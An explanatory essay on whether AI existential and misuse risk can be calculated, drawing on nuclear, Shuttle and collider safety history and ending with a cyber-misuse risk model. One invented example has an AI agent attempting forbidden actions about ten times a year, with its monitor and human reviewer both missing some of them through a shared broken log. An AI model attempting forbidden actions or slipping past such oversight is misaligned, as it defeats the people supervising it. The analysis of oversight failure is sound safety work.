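# Can Existential Risk and Unintended Consequences from AI Be Calculated?

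## What does it mean to calculate a risk?

Quantitative risk analysis means estimating in numbers how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. Engineers developed many of its methods for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, where disasters are too rare to estimate their probability by counting past ones. Researchers and regulators now want similar estimates for artificial intelligence (AI), whose possible harms range from cyberattacks to human extinction. People disagree about whether such estimates are possible and what they would mean.

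A public dispute in September 2026 was about that second point. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, research on making AI systems do what people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in reply to a colleague's resignation post that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was talking about future systems. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he rated the risk from existing models as low.

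Several critics objected more to putting a number on the risk than to the size of the number. Gold (2026) pointed out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed AI causing an extinction and that no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026) complained in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a percentage makes a claim with no data behind it sound scientific. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said much the same about the 10% to 20% chance of extinction given by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into.

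One of the best-known sources of such numbers does not offer his as a forecast. Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that 10% can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would a failure rate for an aircraft or a reactor. Readers have to know what kind of quantity Hubinger's figure is before they can judge the evidence behind it.

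### Scenarios, likelihoods and damage

Specialists have had trouble with the word "risk" too. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define the term. The committee worked for four years, gave up, and advised each author to explain their own usage, as Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis*.

Kaplan had by then helped to write a definition that textbooks still teach. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? An analyst answers by drawing up a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage, and the whole list is the risk:

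R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

The damage can have several parts, such as deaths and lost property, which the analyst need not convert into one currency.

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also gives a shorter formula that many engineers use, in which risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, roughly a thousandth of everyone alive.

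Kaplan and Garrick thought the product of probability and damage misleading, because it equates a rare, huge disaster with a common, small one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all eight billion people has the same product as the certain loss of eight million, but the second loss would leave survivors who could recover. They preferred to keep the whole list of scenarios or draw it as a curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and plots, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

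Under this definition, Hubinger's figure fills in part of one line. It gives the damage (everyone's death) and the probability (above 10% over ten years), but no scenario. Readers can't tell from it how likely AI is to kill a million people, or what chain of events would lead AI to kill everyone. The figure may still be correct, but it is the total probability of scenarios that the post did not list.

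A hazard is a source of possible harm, and the risk it poses depends on the safeguards against it. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, crossing the ocean in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it in a liner, because the liner provides better safeguards. They count awareness as a safeguard too, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is safer than one who does not. A model's skill at breaking into computers is a hazard, and the risk also depends on who can use the model and how well the computers are defended. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, prefers a formula that multiplies hazard by exposure (what stands to be lost) and by vulnerability, and objects that "AI" is far too vague to use as the hazard in such a formula. The objection is persuasive here because the hazard Hubinger had in mind is a kind of system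 that does not exist yet.

An existential risk, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought into use, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Parker (2026) observes in *Could AI End Humanity in 10 Years?* that even a very large cyberattack would normally fall short of that. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction. It has no agreed cut-off, so laws and companies each set their own. One forecasting project that Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)* covers disasters ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of losses to the death of a tenth of the world's population. A probability of "AI catastrophe" therefore means little unless it is clear which of these harms it refers to.

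Any list of scenarios will have gaps. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, said they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this, but replied that every alternative to building reactors also has unlisted scenarios, so the gap alone cannot settle whether to build them. They added that the analyst can include an "other" category and assign it a probability from the evidence, which always includes the fact that nothing in that category has happened so far.

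Unintended consequences are effects that the people acting did not aim at. The sociologist Robert Merton analysed their causes in 1936. Those that someone foresaw belong on the listed lines, and the rest fall under "other". For reactors, years of operation without a surprise are evidence that "other" has a low probability. A future AI system has no such record, and "other" could easily account for most of the probability.

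### Frequency and degree of belief

Much of the disagreement over the 10% arises because "probability" has two meanings. A frequency is how often something happens in a long series of similar cases, such as the share of flights that end in a crash. A subjective probability is a number for how strongly someone expects an event, and it can be given even when there is no such series, as in Kaplan's example of a mission to Mars. Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, since there is only one humanity to observe.

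Kaplan and Garrick explain how a probability that expresses someone's confidence can have a definite meaning. In their example, you draw one coupon blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of 1,000, numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you feel that the coupon's number will be 632 or lower. If you say your horse has a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, others know exactly how confident you are. On this view, probabilities are meant for situations where data are scarce, so a shortage of data is no reason to avoid them.

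Kaplan also did not think that subjective probabilities were arbitrary. The evidence should determine the number through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Two people with the same information should therefore arrive at the same number. To check a number against this standard, an outsider would need the starting probability and each piece of evidence, which a one-line post does not include.

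A risk estimate can include both aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) illustrates both with a die. If you know the die is fair, your uncertainty about which face will come up is aleatory. If the die may be loaded and you don't know how, you also have epistemic uncertainty.

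This difference matters for AI because a single percentage hides it. Suppose Ada and Ben both put the risk of extinction at 10%. Ada thinks that if history could run many times from today, about one run in ten would end in extinction. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that controlling very capable AI is feasible, in which case almost every run ends well, and a 10% chance that it is infeasible, in which case almost every run ends in extinction. His average is also about 10% (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1). But one decisive research result could move Ben's estimate close to 0% or 100%, while Ada would expect no such result. Kaplan and Garrick propose reporting a curve that shows how plausible each possible frequency is. Ada's curve would have one narrow peak at 10%, and Ben's would have peaks near 0% and 100%.

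The economist Frank Knight made a distinction that seems to rule out calculating the risk from AI. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He argued that a business that knows the probability of every outcome can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost. Insurers do this with house fires. Nobody can do it with human extinction, because there is only one humanity and so nothing to average over. In Knight's terms, the danger Hubinger described is an uncertainty and not a risk, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's "risk" covers both of Knight's categories.

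Kaplan would answer that thin evidence gives a broad probability curve, and that reporting a broad curve is honest. He is right that people who refuse to name a number still act on some view of the odds. But when evidence is scarce, the shape of the curve mostly reflects the starting assumptions. Kaplan's own rule also says that an analyst should give the decision-maker the curve, and ">10%" is only one loose bound on it. Knight's objection is therefore stronger against a bare percentage than against expressing ignorance in numbers.

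### Building a number from smaller ones

To estimate the probability of a disaster, engineers usually break it into smaller events, give each a probability and combine the probabilities. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Some of the smaller events, such as a valve sticking, happen often enough for engineers to count them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of the method's two main diagrams to the Reactor Safety Study.

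A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through its possible causes. The analyst joins the causes with AND gates, where every cause must occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and moves forward, branching at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works.

Here is a small event tree with invented numbers. A company runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and about ten times a year the agent attempts something forbidden. An automatic monitor misses 1% of attempts. A human reviewer checks whatever the monitor lets through, and also misses 1%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of attempts. At ten attempts a year, that is 0.001 breaches a year, or an average of one every thousand years.

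Now suppose that the monitor and the reviewer read the same activity log, and that the log is broken and shows nothing for 0.5% of attempts. Both will miss those attempts, however skilled they are. The other half of each one's errors, another 0.5% of attempts, occur independently. The chance that both miss an attempt is now 0.5% from the broken log plus about 0.0025% from both making a mistake on the same attempt.

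| | Independent safeguards | Shared log |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses | 1% | 1% |
| Reviewer misses | 1% | 1% |
| Reviewer misses when the monitor has missed | 1% | about 50% |
| Both miss | 0.01% | about 0.5% |
| Average time between breaches | 1,000 years | about 20 years |

The danger is fifty times greater, but a company that tested each safeguard separately would see no change, because each still misses 1%. The mistake is to multiply the two miss rates. The general rule, as Paté-Cornell gives it, is to multiply the probability of one event by the probability of the other *given the first*, which here is 0.01 × 0.5 rather than 0.01 × 0.01. The flaw is easier to spot on a fault tree, where the broken log enters through an OR gate and makes both safeguards fail by itself. Floods and earthquakes do the same in physical systems by striking every component at once, and Paté-Cornell wants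 analysts to include such dependencies explicitly in the calculation.

The result in this example also depends heavily on how often the log fails, which the company may never have measured. If the log could fail anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time, with each safeguard still missing 1% overall, the average time between breaches could be anywhere from a thousand years down to ten.

Classical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) assumes that analysts can name most of the ways a system might fail before it does. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. These models work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is not easy for outsiders to inspect, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. If analysts miss a way the system can fail, the calculation still produces an estimate, but it is usually too low.

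Every input to the example was invented, yet the calculation still produced a number. Whether anyone should trust such a number depends on where the inputs came from and how earlier calculations of the kind turned out. Even a trustworthy number may leave out something people care about. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Hubinger was answering, accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Cutting the estimate from 10% to 1% would not satisfy someone who objects that nobody asked them before taking the risk. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only together with the benefits, the costs and the other options. They had in mind a rational person weighing all of these, but with AI the people who choose the risk are a small fraction of those who would bear it.

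## How well have past calculations of engineering disasters held up?

In 1953, engineers first tried to calculate the odds of a reactor disaster, and they failed. The statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for American nuclear weapons, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that eight months later the company concluded it could not get realistic figures this way. Its staff had trouble imagining every way a reactor could fail, and their failure records did not suit the method. The statisticians and engineers also knew little about each other's fields. A 1957 government report gave alarming figures for the damage from a worst-case accident, but no realistic probability of one.

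### Nuclear reactors

By the early 1970s engineers had better records of how often components failed, and they had borrowed fault trees from the Minuteman missile programme. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the American regulator, put Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in charge of a new attempt. About sixty people worked on it over three years, and it cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

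Rasmussen's team had to calculate the risk of a core melt because American plants of the type they studied had never had one, in about 200 combined years of operation. In a core melt the fuel overheats and melts, which the team considered the only way a plant could release very large amounts of radioactivity. They put its probability at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the hundred reactors they expected by about 1980. They thought their accident probabilities might be off by a factor of five either way. They calculated an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a motor accident.

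The regulator then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure only that the margins of error were much too narrow. Rasmussen's team had too little data and had struggled to quantify failures with a common cause, which would make the true risk higher than calculated. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes mattered as little as the study implied. But the team had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire, which would make the true risk lower than calculated.

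In a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*), Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were. The Commission later announced that it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable.

In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, who had no gauge showing how much water covered the core, cut back the emergency cooling. The accident confirmed the study's ranking of the dangers. Rasmussen's team had listed small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) among the main contributors to the risk, and Lewis's group had complained that the regulator was paying too little attention to that finding.

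The accident also exposed a gap in the calculation. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, blame the accident mainly on poor diagnostic equipment in the control room. Rasmussen's team had left this out when they estimated the chance that the core would not get its emergency cooling water.

One accident could not settle whether 1 in 20,000 was right. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts at power reactors worldwide in 14,766 reactor-years, or about one in 3,700. Assuming that accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, they calculated a 95% confidence interval of 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442, which excludes 1 in 20,000.

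Other counts differ because people disagree about what to count. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, and Rose and Sweeting count them as one accident because one tsunami caused all three. Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) counts them separately and includes smaller meltdowns, such as the loss of 50 kg of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* has the most recent of these tallies, which runs to the end of 2021 and includes any event that damaged a reactor core.

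| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 5 times higher |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 10 times higher |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 10 times higher |

This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, because his team studied only American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. American reactors had run for a combined 3,731 years by the end of 2011, with one core melt. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 17%, so the American record alone cannot refute the study. Judged by the world's reactors, the estimate was too low by a factor of roughly four to ten. That is respectable for a first attempt, but it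 also suggests that Lewis was right about the margins of error.

Reactor makers and officials have since published far smaller numbers. Westinghouse puts the chance of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at about 1 in 2 million per year, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju tested such figures with Bayes' theorem, starting with no preference among possible accident rates and updating on the accidents so far. This gave a probability of about 4 in a trillion trillion that the true rate is as low as 1 in 10 million. None of the accidents involved these new designs, so the result counts against the new figures only if new reactors resemble old ones. Raju also allowed for steep improvements in safety over time and still could not reconcile the figures with the accident record. These results are strong evidence that the industry's calculations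 tend to come out too low, but weaker evidence about any particular new reactor.

Fukushima also shows how such tiny numbers arise. The tsunami knocked out 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. An analyst who multiplied those probabilities would be wrongly treating the failures as independent, as did the company whose two safeguards shared a log.

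Predictions of damage seem to have been less accurate than predictions of core melts. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared predicted losses with a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents. Events costing more than a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as predicted. Part of the gap may arise because the database includes lost production and damage to the plant, while Rasmussen's team counted the costs of moving people, cleaning land and protecting food and water.

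The losses in the database followed a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rarer than small ones but not by much:

Pr(loss ≥ S) = C / S^0.7

Here C is a constant. A loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare, so a few giant accidents account for most of the damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) found that Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage from 174 accidents since 1946. After Chernobyl, operators improved more at preventing initial failures than at stopping them from spreading. The rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, according to Sornette and colleagues, but the proportion that grew into very large losses did not change noticeably.

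Specialists would reply that these criticisms misunderstand the method's purpose. As Sornette and colleagues acknowledge, engineers and regulators mainly use it to find weak points and decide which safeguards to add, and few of them think its output is the true risk. Three Mile Island supports this defence, because the study had identified the kinds of failure that occurred there. But the defence doesn't justify using the total risk estimate to decide whether a technology is safe enough.

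### The Space Shuttle

NASA tried fault trees in the 1960s and backed away from them because the numbers were so uncertain. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

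Feynman looked for the reasoning behind the managers' figure and found a NASA document arguing that, because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The range safety officer had counted past rocket failures and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100.

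NASA also misread warnings from earlier flights, when hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep as the worst erosion, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The designers had not meant the beam to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor. Because nobody understood what caused the seal erosion, nobody could know whether it would go deeper on a later flight.

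NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. If the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss per flight had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. Under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%.

Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. NASA's safety office later recalculated the risk using what it had learned in thirty years. collectSPACE, a space news site, reported the new estimates as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was *Challenger*'s. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight. These figures also come from models, and the flight record can test them only weakly. At the safety office's figures, NASA should have expected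 two or three losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, and the chance of having one or none was about one in four.

Benjamin and colleagues used the later model to work out what risk a careful analyst would have calculated just before *Challenger*, knowing only the dangers that people then took seriously. That estimate would have been too low by a factor of about five, mostly because it missed risk from the booster seals and from debris hitting the spacecraft. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents showed engineers what to fix. The total risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, because more debris then struck the Shuttle.

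Other rockets show a similar pattern. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely) explains that new launch vehicles fail more often on early flights than predicted because analysts usually model the vehicle as it will be after testing and use have removed many faults. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total early risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and about three times for the American Atlas. For the American Delta, the two risks were about equal because its engineers had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that kept failing.

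They suggest using such ratios to set a safety margin for unrecognised dangers. This gives Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category a number, which is better than leaving it blank. But the method requires failure counts from earlier, similar machines.

### Experiments that might end the world

Physicists at Los Alamos had no earlier cases to count when they asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, so they relied on physics. Their report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski and two colleagues completed in 1946, argued that burning nitrogen would always lose energy through radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, so the fire would go out. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the argument convincing. He notes that Konopinski and his colleagues left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some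 more complicated way, and that they recommended further work. They did not give a probability of catastrophe.

The physicist Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. He reportedly said that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure, but points out that Compton never corrected the published interview. Kent also asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

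In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to follow Compton's example and calculate the chance of losing control of very powerful systems before building them. The request is sensible, but Compton's own probability apparently did not come from a calculation. The physicists at Los Alamos had a good argument, but it did not include a probability.

In 1999 people began to worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. They feared it might create a "strangelet", a clump of an unusual kind of matter that would convert every nucleus it touched and eventually consume the Earth. Brookhaven asked four physicists to investigate. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they wrote that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that observations also ruled it out.

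The observations concerned cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have caused similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions easily made dangerous strangelets, one of them should have destroyed the Moon by now. Physicists can calculate how large the risk could be before the Moon's survival became surprising. A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, used the observed rate of exploding stars in the same way. Its main result was a chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

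Kent objected to how both groups derived and interpreted these limits. The derivations relied on assumptions about how strangelets form, how fast they move and whether they survive collisions, but neither group said how confident it was in those assumptions. A small chance of being wrong does little harm in ordinary research, but Kent wrote in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that even a one in a million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the question is whether an experiment could destroy the Earth.

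The CERN group also wrote that its limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years is 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to one expected catastrophe over 500 million years. If the risk is constant, the limit therefore does not rule out a chance of about 63% that the Earth would be destroyed in that time.

Kent's main complaint concerned what counts as an acceptable risk. With six billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone equals 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000. Kent thought that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. He then compared the limits with British rules for radioactive waste, which by his reading do not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applying the same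 standard to the whole population gives roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year, far below either group's limits. (By the same measure, Compton's threshold would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in the world of 1945.)

Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He had a point, since the resulting figure of 120 was the most the observations allowed, not an estimate of what would happen. Kent agrees that the true risk may well be zero. But both groups had originally presented the limits as enough to show that the collider was safe, so Kent was right to ask whether anyone would accept a risk that large. The Brookhaven panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions and said it relied on the theoretical arguments.

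### When the safety argument may be wrong

Theoretical arguments can be wrong too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of catastrophe has two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

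The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Then:

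P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A much lower figure in the report would hardly change the total. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would still leave a total of about one in a million.

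An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers predicted that a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

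The argument for RHIC's safety also had a flaw. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running.

The hardest number to defend is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be for a collider. If it were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would fall back to about one in a billion. The history of RHIC gives some reason to choose a low value, because Tegmark and Bostrom still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year after they repaired the argument. The formula shows only that a safety report cannot justify a probability much smaller than the chance that it contains a serious mistake. It doesn't show that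 colliders are dangerous, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty tends to raise an estimate that is already close to zero, because almost any correction would be upward. This reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe, as some worry. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so. Not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

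Analysts can reduce the problem by adding independent arguments. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three for why any tiny black holes the LHC produced would be harmless. Several physical theories imply that they would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they were stable and neutral, cosmic rays would have produced some that destroyed certain dense stars, but astronomers can still see those stars. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still wanted more work on the chance of error. Adding arguments also helps less if they share an assumption.

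The correction matters much less for large estimates. Ord and colleagues note that it might change 10% to 10.001%. It would undermine an AI company's claim of a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, but it hardly affects Hubinger's 10%. That estimate is hard to assess because nobody has published an argument for it that others could check for flaws.

### What engineers had that AI developers lack

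In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. Nuclear regulators, for example, required designers to show that a plant could withstand "credible" accidents, such as losing its outside power supply, but not a meteor strike. They required this years before anyone could calculate how likely those accidents were. Such a guarantee covers only the events on the regulators' list, which is one reason to estimate probabilities as well.

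Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to adopt the same combination but think developers cannot yet provide the guarantees. Engineers design a reactor part by part and know what each part is for, whereas developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and have no blueprint that explains its behaviour. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. They credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in older industries, though this kind of comparison cannot show how much it contributed.

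Well-understood physics made many of the earlier calculations possible. Konopinski could use laws that hold for every bomb to work out how fast hot nitrogen loses energy. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a more capable AI model will do. Reactors and rockets also contain many standard parts. Rasmussen's team had never seen an American power plant melt down, but they had failure records for pumps and valves. Developers can count an AI model's errors too, but its next version may fail differently. Confirming a very low failure rate through ordinary testing also takes an impractical number of trials.

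Engineering disasters were also easier to define than AI disasters. Rasmussen's team could start from one event, the melting of the core, and physics ruled out a nuclear explosion. Even so, they missed important ways a meltdown could happen. Rose and Sweeting, in *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), see the accident record as support for the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that major accidents are unavoidable in systems like reactors. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. An AI agent with internet access could cause harm in far more ways than a reactor can, and some of them depend on how other people and systems respond.

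*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that *Challenger* and AI differ only in degree. The Shuttle's engineers had no large trials of the Shuttle either, and decision-makers often must rely on rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make estimates before the data are in, but the difference in degree is large. Feynman could check the managers' figure against nearly 2,900 rocket flights, while nobody has a similar record of AI systems escaping human control. Misuse is a more promising place to start because analysts have records of criminals attacking computers from long before AI could help them.

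## How is the risk of AI misuse calculated?

AI companies mostly test what a model can do and add safeguards when it reaches a set level of ability, without estimating how much harm would follow. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a six-step method for estimating that harm, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025). An analyst chooses attack scenarios, breaks each one into parts, estimates the risk without AI, picks tests that indicate how capable an AI model is, asks experts how much a model of that ability would help attackers, and combines the answers in a computer simulation. The researchers developed the method on cyberattacks because AI is already raising that risk and the harm is fairly easy to express in dollars.

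For each scenario, the analyst multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Here is an example with invented figures, in which AI raises each of the four by half.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 7.5% |
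| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $101 million |

Risk analysts call the help that AI gives an attacker "uplift". If AI raises each of the four numbers in the calculation by 50%, the loss rises about fivefold, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.06. An analyst who looked only at the chance of success would see a 50% uplift and miss most of the danger. Errors multiply in the same way, so overestimating each number by 50% makes the estimated loss about five times too high.

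### From a test score to a yearly loss

The analyst starts by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cybercrime, Murray and colleagues' categories gave 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they dropped the unrealistic ones and favoured attacks that had been common in the past or that AI seemed likely to change. They think the resulting bias towards familiar crimes is reasonable for a forecast covering the next 12 months, but acknowledge that it could miss something wholly new, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a program that copies itself.

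Next, the analyst splits the chance of success into stages. Suppose a criminal has to get into a network, spread through it and lock the files. If half of all attempts get in, 40% of those spread, and a quarter of those lock the files, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%. Short stages are easier to match with a test of AI ability. But attackers may reach the same goal by an unlisted route. An expert who estimates how often skilled attackers get in, by whatever means, can allow for such routes without naming them. These models can also include a "leak" term for unlisted routes, similar to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity.

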